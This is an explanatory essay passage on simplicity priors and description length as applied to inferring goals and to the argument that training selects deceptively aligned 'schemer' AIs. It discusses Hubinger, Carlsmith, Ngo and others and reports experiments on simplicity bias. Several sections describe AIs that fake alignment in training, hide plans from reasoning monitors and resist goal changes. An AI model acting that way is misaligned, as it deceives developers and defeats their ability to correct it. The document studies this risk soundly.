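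The arguments may also prove too much, because similar arguments could be made about physics, where few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. A degenerate split has empty initial conditions and one law that lists everything that ever happens. The true split is hard to find, and it contains information that the bare history lacks, such as what would have happened under other conditions.

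Armstrong answers that a sensible pair determines a bias for every situation as well as the behaviour. The bias is how far the person's choice falls short of the best one. Under the sensible pair, Ana's bias is 0 at lunch and 1 in the evening. The indifferent and greedy pairs make it 0 everywhere, and the anti-greedy pair makes it 1 everywhere. A real person's biases under a sensible pair would be far more complicated, and a program for that pair has to be long enough to generate them as well as the behaviour.

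Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates this with an auction. A bidder offers €40 for milk chocolate and €30 for dark chocolate, but bids €10 more if the announcer has just mentioned 60 and €10 less if the announcer has just mentioned 0. These bids fit someone who prefers milk chocolate and is biased by irrelevant numbers. They also fit someone who prefers milk chocolate and enjoys naming a price close to the last number they heard, or someone who prefers dark chocolate but adds €10 when the announcer calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and takes off €10 when the announcer calls the dark chocolate "sour". Armstrong lists six such combinations. Choosing between them takes log2 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't provide.

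An experimenter could let the bidder choose the number that the announcer mentions. A bidder who enjoys matching the number might choose 0, so that they would be happy paying a low price, while a bidder with the bias might choose at random. But interpreting the choice this way relies on knowing that people want money and may not notice their own biases. Without that knowledge, the observer can explain any choice by assuming that the bidder is perfectly rational and has another unusual preference.

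By the chain rule, the strength of Armstrong's answer depends on how many more bits are needed to specify the biases once the shortest program for the behaviour is given. If that program already keeps wants and weaknesses in separate parts, a few bits are enough to point to those parts, but otherwise the biases could add many more. The dispute therefore depends on how the shortest program for human behaviour works, which nobody knows. Evolution gave people many separate drives, and nobody has found a component of the brain that stores one reward for the rest of the brain to maximise. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

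The result about reversed pairs holds even if the sensible pair is the shortest, because a simplicity prior disfavours its reversal by at most c bits, the few that the minus signs take. Another reference machine could make the reversal the shorter of the two. Any theory has a twin with two cancelling minus signs, which is harmless in physics because a physicist uses the laws and initial conditions together. But an AI built to help Ana would take the reward and discard the planner, and a minus sign would then make it pursue the opposite of what she wants.

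### Judging whether a system has a goal at all

Description length may be more useful for deciding whether a system is an agent. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system: as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which picks the best action for some goal, apart from random errors. The ideal version gives shorter rules and goals more weight and starts the two kinds of description at even odds. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the system is an agent. For example, a network that plays Go well has a very long description as a device, because its rule is a huge list of numbers, but a short one as an agent that wants to win at Go. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally long.

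Nobody can compute the ideal version. Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler one on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis had four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal weights, so description length played no part in choosing between goals. The method gave these approximate odds:

| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
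| Went straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |

On another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. The odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device rather than an agent if agents never change their goals, but about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent if they occasionally do. The assumption about how agents choose therefore determined whether the same movements pointed to a device or an agent.

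The assumption that errors are random matters just as much. It excludes anti-greedy planners from the start. It would also lead us to infer the wrong goal for Ana, because her lapses come every evening, and a goal of soup at lunch and cake in the evening fits her choices without any errors.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues built on this work in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) and call it the most closely related to their own, but their measure doesn't weight goals by length. For a proposed goal, it measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system pursues the goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, and one that always does scores 0.69. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because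 a goal and its opposite predict behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could fix this by giving a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. That would work for the mouse, but it assumes that agents do better than chance at getting what they want.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use a rough substitute for simplicity, treating a reward as simple if it is zero almost everywhere. They measure how much more likely a policy is to result from pursuing a randomly drawn reward than from choosing a policy at random. In small artificial environments, their classifiers could tell reward-seeking policies from random ones. They couldn't reliably tell policies for simple rewards from policies for rewards spread over every transition, so the substitute for simplicity added little in these tests.

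Xu and Rivera also discuss a definition by Kosoy that uses description length directly. Each goal's score is the length of the shortest policy that achieves it at least as well as the observed policy, minus the length of the goal. A system counts as an agent to the extent that some goal has a high score. Degenerate explanations get low scores. The greedy reward takes about as many bits to describe as the behaviour it explains, so its score is close to zero. If the reward is 0 everywhere, or if the system always gets the lowest possible reward, a trivial policy does at least as well. But a goal that people have and consistently fail to achieve also gets a low score, because the definition only recognises goals that a system pursues competently.

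*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can distinguish these goals, but one can always add a condition that no experiment has tested. A simplicity prior favours the shortest version, which is a reasonable guess about a mouse but may not be exactly what the mouse wants.

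### Adding assumptions about mistakes

A person's behaviour and a simplicity prior don't determine the person's goal without assumptions about how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions. The assumptions might take few bits to write down. Armstrong has suggested that an AI that already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

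*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes a more practical approach, recording behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and training a system to infer rewards from behaviour. If an experimenter pays people for points in a game, the players' errors are fairly easy to identify. Applying the trained system to choices about careers or friendships assumes that people make the same kinds of error there, and nobody knows the correct rewards for those choices to check the system's results against.

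The length of a person's goal also depends on these assumptions. Under the indifferent explanation, Ana's reward takes almost no bits to state, while under the greedy one it is about as long as a description of everything she would ever do. Estimates of the length of human values avoid both extremes because they measure what people would want by their own considered standards. But that already treats Ana's evening cake as a mistake, and someone who thought the soup was her mistake would measure a different goal.

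## The argument that training selects the shortest goal

Developers who train an AI face much the same problem as someone who infers a person's goals from their choices. Training responds to what the AI does, and many different goals lead to the same behaviour. The goal the AI ends up with therefore depends partly on the inductive bias of the training process, which is its tendency to produce one solution rather than another that fits the training data equally well. If training tends to produce short solutions, weighting goals by length gives us some information about the goals real systems will have, as well as a way to define "a random goal".

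Evan Hubinger argued along these lines in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). Hubinger's best guess was that training, by default, produces AIs that have an arbitrary long-term goal and only pretend to share their developers' aims.

### A world model, an optimiser and an objective

The systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training method called gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that improves performance. Hubinger imagines training so varied that no network can do well without understanding both the world and exactly what its developers want. In one real experiment, an AI trained to fetch a gold coin learned to run to the right instead, because the coin was always at the right edge of the screen. Developers can fix that by moving the coin. After enough such fixes, every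 network that still does well understands what its developers want, but different networks may act on that understanding for different reasons.

Hubinger compares these networks to people who follow the Bible, an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Jesus follows it because he wants the same things as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible turns out to say, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows it to the letter because he is afraid of hell. An AI like Pascal has some unrelated long-term goal and behaves well so that training won't change that goal. In training it does exactly what an AI like Jesus or Luther does. Carlsmith calls this kind of AI a schemer.

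To compare their lengths, Hubinger treats each AI as a world model, an optimiser that searches for actions, and an objective for the optimiser to pursue:

length of the AI ≈ length of world model + length of optimiser + length of objective.

All three AIs have to understand the same world and plan equally well, so the first two terms are about the same for each, and only the objectives differ.

| Kind of AI | Shortest objective that still gives good performance |
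|---|---|
| Has the developers' goal (Jesus) | the whole of that goal |
| Defers to the developers (Luther) | a reference that picks out what they want in every situation |
| Schemes (Pascal) | any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins for ever |

The objectives in the first two rows get longer as the developers' aims get more complicated. The one in the last row stays the same length, so scheming becomes the shortest option once the aims are complicated enough.

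Hubinger thinks the reference in the middle row is hard to get right, even though it may look short. A duckling trying to follow its mother can use the rule "follow the first thing you see", which fails if a human hatched the egg. An AI might similarly learn to do whatever a certain person says, or to follow whatever instructions are stored on a certain computer. These usually match what the developers want, but thorough training would include the cases where they don't. Gradient descent would then have to keep correcting the reference. A schemer wouldn't need these corrections because it is trying to do whatever training rewards, so it follows the real mother once it learns which bird she is.

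Hubinger doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly into parts. The argument is also weaker when the training objective is itself short, as it is for a language model that only has to predict the next word. In the comments, Hubinger gave rough probabilities and asked readers not to take them too seriously. He put about 90% on deceptive alignment eventually emerging if reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments is scaled up without limit, and about 30% on language models being deceptively aligned if language modelling turns out to be the first route to transformative AI.

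### Slower thinking and the size of the gap

Scheming takes extra reasoning. As Carlsmith describes it, a schemer has to reason backwards from something it wants after training to the conclusion that it should do well now, and then predict what doing well will involve. An AI that already has the developers' goal can skip those steps. Description length doesn't measure these extra steps, but a training process that also favoured fast computation would penalise the schemer for them.

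Hubinger considers this the most hopeful part of the analysis but doesn't expect it to help much. The size of a network usually limits its computation without favouring networks that use less. Developers also keep building bigger networks, because extra computation allows slower but simpler algorithms, which tend to work better on new problems. Networks only just big enough to fit their training data often do worst on new data. Hubinger concludes that real-world patterns tend to be simple rather than quick to compute, and that developers who want capable systems will move away from favouring speed. A commenter replied that computing power is always scarce, so the faster of two equally good networks should still have an advantage.

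Favouring a low average time instead of a low maximum might discourage scheming more. It would discourage scheming on easy tasks, where the extra steps take time without improving the result. On hard tasks that require long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to do well.

The importance of this argument depends on how much shorter the schemer's description is. Hubinger calls this difference the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". If they are 10 bits underwater, training favours the schemer by about 1,000 to 1. A modest change, such as training several networks and combining them, might reverse that. If they are 10,000 bits underwater, the odds in the schemer's favour are a 3,011-digit number to 1, and developers may have to redesign training completely. Even at 10 bits, someone who trained a thousand networks could expect about one good one, but would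 need a way to recognise it that didn't rely on its behaviour in training.

Hubinger thinks penalising suspicious reasoning in the text an AI writes while working on a problem would gain perhaps two bits. The penalty would eliminate schemers that reveal their plans in writing, but the shortest schemer that keeps its plans out of the text is probably only slightly longer. Hubinger did not know the size of the gap, but would be surprised if it were only one or two bits in either direction.

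### What "simple" could mean for a network

Carlsmith examined the argument in a 2023 report on scheming and complained that discussions of it are often vague about what "simple" means. Hubinger's official measure is the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Like any description length, this depends on the language, and Carlsmith didn't want to rely on simplicity realism to avoid this problem.

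Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that the network itself uses for the algorithm. Nobody has to translate anything, and parameters are a resource that training really does have to allocate. (The design of the network then plays the part of the reference machine, so a different design could give a different ordering.)

People also use "simple" to mean no more than "probable", which Carlsmith calls trivial simplicity. Suppose each of a town's thousand residents is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is a simpler hypothesis than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", because it takes less evidence to establish. In the same sense, "training will produce a schemer" is a simple hypothesis for anyone who already thinks that most networks that do well are schemers. This restates the counting argument. It doesn't imply that any particular schemer's algorithm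 is short, so a bias towards short algorithms doesn't strengthen the argument.

Carlsmith's favourite reason to expect a bias towards using few parameters is that a network can use the ones it saves for something else, and so perform better. There is also a theoretical result called the Levin bound. If someone sets a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a function f is at most

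2^(−K(f) + c),

where c doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that this is close to empty, because one can derive a bound of this kind from any random process. Given the process, its likelier outcomes automatically have shorter codes, so "likely" and "simple" coincide by construction. The bound also works in only one direction. It prevents complicated functions from being very probable, but it allows simple ones to be improbable too. Whether real networks favour simple functions has to be settled by experiment.

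Even a strong bias towards simple predictions might not extend to goals. Simple predictions do well because many patterns in the world are simple. But unless some moral theory is objectively true, there is no correct goal for a simple guess to match. Carlsmith compares a training process that simplified goals anyway to a person who thinks morality has no right answers but still prefers a simple moral theory, because simple answers have worked well on other questions.

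Carlsmith also doubts that the first two terms in Hubinger's sum cancel. A schemer needs to work out when to cooperate and when it can safely stop. Hubinger counts this as extra running time, but it might also require extra parameters, which would offset some of what the schemer saves on its objective.

### What it costs to store a concept and to point at one

If the terms do cancel, the next step is to estimate how many parameters a short goal saves. Carlsmith starts with a model that has a trillion parameters. Suppose it uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, for concepts about as complex as honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each one then takes at most

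10,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters.

A schemer whose goal took one parameter would save 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model. Carlsmith thinks this estimate is generous, since an unabridged dictionary has around 500,000 words. If the model had that many concepts of this complexity, each would take at most 20,000 parameters.

But the schemer can't save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty. To pretend to be honest in every test its developers devise, it needs a good idea of what they mean by the word. So the relevant quantity is K(goal | W), the length of the goal given a world model W that already contains the concept. The goal can contain a pointer to the concept instead of storing it again.

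A commenter on Hubinger's talk made the same objection. A schemer's planning must include something like "for now, do whatever the developers are rewarding", so its planner must be able to refer to what the developers reward. An honest AI's objective can use the same reference, which adds about as much description length as it does for the schemer.

Hubinger's distinction between a network's parameters and its computation partly answers the objection. A network might not store a finished account of what its developers want. It could work this out for each task from general knowledge, leaving nothing stored for a pointer to refer to. An honest AI could do the same, but only if its objective already specified which question to answer, and Hubinger considers that reference hard to get right. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a schemer also has to ask the right question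 about its developers to fool them.

A pointer to a complicated concept need not be longer than a pointer to a simple one, as with Armstrong's charity worker. Carlsmith's example is wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty, which probably takes more parameters to represent than pleasure does. But for a network that has learned both concepts, the objective is "go for that" in either case, and it isn't clear why the pointer should be longer for wabi-sabi.

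Pointing to a more complex concept would take more bits if, for example, a network kept its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first. If pleasure were number 15 and wabi-sabi number 125,355, the first number would take 4 bits to write in binary and the second would take 17. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts in anything like this way, and even if they did, a concept that takes thousands more parameters to represent would take only 13 more bits to point to.

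Carlsmith thinks the argument is strongest when based only on the lengths of the pointers to concepts, not on how complex the concepts are. Suppose goals are numbered, with the developers' goal at 12,634 and reward at 35,364. If any goal that leads to scheming is among the first 100, a schemer has the shortest pointer. Almost any long-term goal can lead to scheming, so there are far more chances for one to have a low number.

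To estimate this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts that could become goals. Each concept can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the honest goal has a pointer of average length, the schemer saves at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is 50 parameters, or one in 20 billion for a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith expects the details of this argument to be tricky and does not try to work them out.

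### Whether 50 bits is a small difference

Whether this advantage is small depends on how training converts length into probability. Carlsmith measures the advantage against the size of the network. That makes sense if training favours short goals only because spare parameters can do other useful work, since 50 more parameters in a trillion would hardly change performance. But if training produced each network with a probability of 2^-length, a 50-bit advantage would mean odds of about 10^15 to 1. In the numbered list, the 7 bits between the developers' goal and a goal at number 100 would mean odds of 128 to 1. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that probability follows length like this, but Hubinger's talk of being underwater depends on that assumption.

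Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives an idea of what the conversion might look like. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare a simple, misaligned solution S with a complicated, aligned solution C. Each has a loss L, which measures its average error, and a complexity λ, which is lower when many nearby settings of the parameters work about equally well. Leaving out smaller terms, after n training examples

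log odds of S over C = (λ_C − λ_S) × log n − (L_S − L_C) × n.

The second term grows faster than the first, so enough data will always favour the more accurate solution, though this may take a long time. If C's complexity is higher by 50 and S's loss is higher by 0.001, S stays ahead until about 670,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that an aligned solution could lose for part of training even when the data specify the developers' aims perfectly.

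A schemer that behaves perfectly in training has the same loss as an honest AI, so the second term disappears in Hubinger's case. The odds in favour of the less complex solution are then n raised to the power of the difference in λ. After a million examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of a million to one, and more data makes them longer still. This result is closer to Hubinger's exponential weighting than to Carlsmith's fraction of a trillion.

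However, the formula describes Bayesian inference, in which every setting of the parameters keeps some probability, and gradient descent only resembles this. The formula also compares whole solutions, so any extra machinery that scheming requires would count against the schemer. Nobody has measured λ for a schemer and its honest counterpart. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It suggests that a model trained to predict human preferences will also favour the simpler of two patterns that fit about equally well, and that training an AI on that model's scores can amplify this bias.

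### The hydrogen test

If training strongly favours short goals, it should produce very short ones. Carlsmith imagines that "maximise hydrogen" happens to be the shortest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed world model. By this argument, training would produce schemers that want hydrogen, even if their training was all about gold coins. Carlsmith finds this hard to believe. People who worry about schemers usually imagine goals connected to training, such as getting gold things for ever. Human goals are also clearly related to the reproductive success that evolution selected for, though evolution may depend more on its path than training does.

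The obvious repair is to assume that concepts that matter in training become easier to turn into goals. Humans, for example, find "threat" a simpler concept than "hydrogen", presumably because threats mattered much more to their ancestors. But this would also make the developers' intended goal and the reward easier to turn into goals, since few things matter more in training. Carlsmith's later essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related point that language models have to learn what helpfulness and honesty mean very early, from huge amounts of human writing. An AI can understand such concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that learning them early makes them more likely to shape what it wants.

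A strong bias towards short goals would also remove much of the reason to scheme. A schemer plays along in training to protect its goal, but this doesn't work if training will shorten the goal anyway. Hubinger replied that the AI might reason about what kind of AI it should be, since there is some chance that it already has the goal that training favours. Carlsmith answered that an AI able to see that its goal could be shorter would know that it didn't have the favoured goal.

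Hubinger has another argument that doesn't predict a goal involving hydrogen. The argument from length assumes that training reaches much the same solution whatever route it takes. If the route matters, the result depends on which changes to the network improve performance quickly. Early in training, an AI might pick up a rough goal such as getting gold coins in the current game. Once it understands how training works, a small change that made it want gold coins for ever would immediately give it a reason to do everything its developers reward. After that, no change to the goal would improve performance further, so the AI would keep wanting gold coins. This final goal, left over from early training, may be short, but training wouldn't have selected it for being the shortest.

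This version avoids Carlsmith's objection, but its conclusion is less general because it depends on the order in which an AI learns things. An AI that acquired its developers' goal before it understood training would have nothing to gain from scheming. Hubinger thinks that order is unlikely when the goal is complicated. The commenter who raised the objection about pointers also doubted that making a goal long-term is such a small change, since many aims an AI learns make sense only at a certain point in a task, such as wrapping up its work near the end.

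### Intelligence as compression

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a different way AIs could end up with simple goals, which depends on their becoming more intelligent. Ngo presented the argument as an attempt to make sense of Yudkowsky's views, without endorsing it or claiming that Yudkowsky would. It concerns AIs that want to fill the universe with a tiny pattern that means nothing to humans. Yudkowsky calls these patterns "molecular squiggles" and says the better-known paperclips were originally meant as an example of them.

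The argument has three premises:

- More intelligent agents compress their representations more. Being intelligent largely consists in finding patterns, and a pattern lets an agent store a rule and a few exceptions instead of every detail.
- The simplest goals are ones that apply very widely and that an agent can evaluate by adding up scores for many small parts of the world. A volume of space a few atoms wide can contain a squiggle, but one can't tell from it how much freedom or justice there is. And "in this room" requires a definition of a room, with all its borderline cases, whereas "everywhere we can reach" is comparatively clean.
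- As AIs become more intelligent, their goals keep getting simpler until they approach goals of this kind.

Ngo argues that training may not prevent the last step. Training would penalise an AI that started making squiggles, but a schemer behaves well whatever its goal is, so its goal can keep getting simpler without any visible change. Ngo sees a human parallel in utilitarianism, where each simpler version of the theory discards more of what most people value. Some utilitarians keep a long list of things that are good for people. Others care only about satisfied preferences, which is simpler but counts even pointless ones. Others care only about pleasure, and the most extreme of these would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces it most efficiently.

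The most direct objection is that compressing a world model doesn't simplify the goals defined on it. One commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. When the AI learns the concept of an even number, it can store its goal in fewer bits, but it will accept the same numbers as before. Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent animals also represent things that simpler ones can't. A dog's goals seem more complicated than those of a single-celled organism, and a mathematician's more complicated than a dog's.

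Ngo replied that some goals don't survive a change of concepts. Someone who believes that the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning that it is round, they could keep this goal only by maintaining an imaginary physics alongside the real one. They are more likely to replace it with a goal that is simple in their new terms, such as reaching the poles or going into space. This example shows that learning can change goals and that simplicity may influence the change, but not that the change continues until only squiggles are left. Going into space is still recognisably descended from the old goal, and a goal about people wouldn't need replacing as long as people remained a useful concept.

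Ngo also raised doubts about the argument in a follow-up. A mind that stored only the laws of physics would take far too long to work out any chemistry, so intelligent agents keep many facts that they could derive. Ngo therefore replaced compression with the vaguer idea that intelligent agents organise their knowledge around a few deep principles. A park ranger who learns about evolution doesn't forget facts about the animals in the park, but can see how they fit together. Goals might become better organised in the same way without becoming short. An AI would also have a reason to resist such changes, because an AI with a changed goal would usually serve its current goal badly.

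When Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small squiggles, Yudkowsky guessed odds of 1 to 3, a probability of one in four. He had never considered the question before that day, and thought the figure might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If the odds were off by two orders of magnitude, the probability could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 97%.

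Yudkowsky expects the patterns to be small because any AI that scores a point for each object of some kind can make more of them by making each one as small as possible. This reason has little to do with description length. Yudkowsky also said that an AI's goals could be far more complicated than human ones. Gradient descent might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive when the AI reflects on what it wants. Random detail might also become fixed early in that reflection. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the result being worthless to humans, and giant mechanical clocks would be as worthless as squiggles. The argument therefore requires that it be hard to give an AI acceptable goals, but not that training favour short ones.

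### Selection by behaviour

More recent work gives description length a smaller role. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), start from the principle that a motivation gains influence over an AI if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. An AI that wants reward does well by this standard, as do a schemer and an AI with a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn the most reward. The developers' intended motivation often does worse, because real reward signals have flaws that AIs with other motivations exploit. Hubinger's comparison leaves out this disadvantage because it assumes training so thorough that an honest AI scores as well as a schemer.

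Several motivations still tie, so the choice between them depends on other influences. Mallen and Shlegeris include simplicity among these. They point out that people usually mean the simplicity of the goal alone, but that the simplicity of all the parameters producing the behaviour may be what matters. By that measure, scheming and wanting reward both have an advantage over the patchwork, because each covers every situation with a single motivation.

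Description length can also count against scheming. A schemer needs machinery for recognizing when to stop pursuing reward and act on its real goal. If that time never comes in training, the network would be simpler without this machinery, and removing it would leave an AI that just wants reward. A schemer could therefore have the shortest goal but be a longer program overall than an AI that just wants reward.

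The other influences include speed, the larger number of goals that lead to scheming, and habits left over from learning to imitate human text. Training also stops long before it finds the best possible behaviour, so a motivation that fits slightly worse can survive if it was likely to begin with. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise predicts that inductive biases will determine which goals carry over to new situations. It describes the emergence of undesirable long-term goals as the most uncertain step towards deceptive alignment, because the wrong goals that AIs are known to have learned were not long-term.

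*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026), which Mallen co-wrote, compares two goals that differ only in scope: reward for the task the AI is doing, and reward for every copy of the AI across all tasks. A small change in what the AI regards as itself might be enough to turn one goal into the other. The post tentatively gives a 55% probability to the narrow goal, 25% to the broad goal in an AI that hides it during training, and 20% to the broad goal in an AI that doesn't hide it. These estimates are for the near future and assume that the AI wants reward in one of these ways. They depend mainly on how AIs think of themselves, how well they can hide a goal, and whether training tasks affect one another. The post includes speed among its reasons for expecting the narrow goal, but it doesn't use the length of the goals.

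Selection by behaviour is a poor guide to an AI's goals if each step of training depends heavily on what came before. For example, an AI that is caught cheating early on may never try a subtler way of cheating that would have earned more reward. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a more important omission from the model is that AIs may change their motivations by thinking about them. Ngo's utilitarians arrived at their simple goals this way, and Yudkowsky thought reflection could also leave an AI with goals more complicated than any human's.

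## Experiments on simplicity in neural networks

Hubinger's argument that training selects short goals assumes that training resembles a universal prior, at least in making longer solutions exponentially less likely. Experiments support something like this for functions, the rules networks use to turn inputs into outputs. There is much less evidence about goals, and nobody seems to have measured the length of a network's learned goal.

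### What random parameters produce

The simplest test involves no training. Researchers set a network's parameters at random, record which function it computes, and repeat. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with functions that take seven binary digits and return a 0 or a 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function amounts to a string of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. If random parameters made them all equally likely, 100 million random networks would almost certainly compute 100 million different functions. Instead, some functions came up far more often than others, and the common ones were simple. The probability of a function f was at most about

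2^(−a × C(f) + b),

where a and b are constants and C(f) is a computable stand-in for K(f).

The stand-in was Lempel-Ziv complexity. Lempel-Ziv compression, which many file compressors use, shortens a string by replacing repeated pieces with references to earlier ones. It detects repetition but misses other patterns, such as the rule that generates the digits of pi. The result also depends on the order of the 128 inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses the same stand-in and reports that other measures of complexity give similar results.

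Like the Levin bound, this one holds in only one direction. The theory behind it proves only that any bias a network has will take this form, not that the network is biased.

Real networks get their parameters from training, which might add a bias of its own. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated the probability that gradient descent ends up with each function and the probability that random parameters compute it, given that they fit all the training data. The two probabilities agreed closely for several standard networks and data sets, which suggests that the bias comes mainly from the network and not from gradient descent. This comparison needs no stand-in for K, because it compares two probabilities. It also gives some support to treating training as Bayesian inference, as singular learning theory does. However, the agreement was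 only approximate, and the networks were classifiers, not agents.

### Weakening the bias

To test whether networks do well on new data because of their bias toward simplicity, Mingard and colleagues looked for a way to weaken that bias and see what else changed. Each unit in a network passes its input through a fixed curve called an activation function. With one common curve, tanh, drawing the random parameters from a wider distribution makes the network more chaotic and its functions less simple. With another, ReLU, the width of the distribution makes hardly any difference. They drew 100 million parameter settings for a ten-layer tanh network, using distribution widths from 1 to 8.

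At width 1, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^-K, using Lempel-Ziv complexity to approximate K. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These effects cancel, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. As with the universal prior, any particular complicated function was unlikely, but there were so many that complicated functions were common as a group.

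Small departures from 2^-K make a great difference. If the probability falls as 2^(−αK) instead, the functions with complexity 100 together have 2^(80 × (1−α)) times the probability of the functions with complexity 20:

| α | All functions of complexity 100 against all of complexity 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 × 10^12 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 65,536 to 1 |
| 1 | even |
| 1.2 | 1 to 65,536 |

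Mingard and colleagues estimate that at width 8 the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, yet the network nearly always produced complicated ones. Applying these results to goals would therefore require knowing α, not just that each simple function is more probable than each complicated one.

The team then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test half. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complicated. Over 1,000 training runs, the function that the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the other network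 usually learned a more complicated one. So a network can fit its training data perfectly and still learn a simpler function than its trainers intended. Hubinger's argument requires this to happen with goals, which this experiment did not test, since each function was just a list of 128 answers.

The experiment also suggests how to weigh simplicity against fit to the training data. A function that gives wrong answers on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of about (1 − ε)^m of getting m training examples right. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this by the probability that random parameters produce such a function, and the result closely predicted how complicated the trained networks' functions would be. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs gets 64 examples right about once in 850 tries. It would have to be about 10 bits simpler than the correct function to be an equally likely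 outcome of training, or about 97 bits simpler if there were 640 examples.

Nobody can list a network's answers to every possible image, so for handwritten digits and everyday objects Mingard and colleagues used a different stand-in for complexity. This was the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between different answers lie among the inputs. On the digits, widening the distribution of initial weights made random networks compute more complicated functions. On both sets of images, it led trained networks to make more errors. This matches the earlier pattern, but it doesn't show that probability falls as 2^-K for images, since the two stand-ins measure different things. Mingard and colleagues also think that much of the recent progress in large systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training algorithm adds.

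The strength of the bias depends on a network's design as well as on the spread of its parameters. *Neural Redshift* (Teney et al., 2024) examined untrained networks using three approximate measures of complexity: the frequencies of the waves that make up a function, the order of its polynomials, and its compressed length. It found that a preference for simple functions depends on components such as ReLU and isn't a property of neural networks in general. One can build networks that prefer functions of any chosen complexity. Engineers may have kept the common components partly because a preference for simple functions works well on the problems people care about.

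Other researchers have measured the complexity of the parameters themselves. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) studies networks whose parameters can take only two values. It approximates the parameters' description length with the Block Decomposition Method, which cuts a pattern into small blocks and combines estimates of how short a program could print each one. A network with simple parameters must compute a simple function, because a short program can generate the parameters and run the network. But a simple function can also have complicated parameters, so measuring the parameters can overstate the function's description length.

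### Networks compared with Solomonoff prediction

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a trained network can imitate Solomonoff's method of prediction. They generated training data by running random programs on a small universal machine with seven instructions. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps, had 200 memory cells, and could print up to 256 symbols. With unlimited data, running time and network capacity, a network that learned to predict these outputs perfectly would exactly match Solomonoff's method on that machine.

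Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network in three sizes. Larger networks predicted better, and all of them predicted the outputs of longer programs less accurately. Their losses were also lower than what the paper calls the Solomonoff upper bound, which is a ceiling on the losses of Solomonoff's ideal method. The researchers calculated this bound from the length of the program behind each sequence, after deleting redundant instructions. No predictor can beat the ideal method on average when the data come from the universal prior itself, but the method's losses could be much lower than the bound, because a shorter program might print the same sequence, and so might many other programs. Beating the bound therefore shows that the networks found real patterns without seeing the programs, but not how close they came to the ideal.

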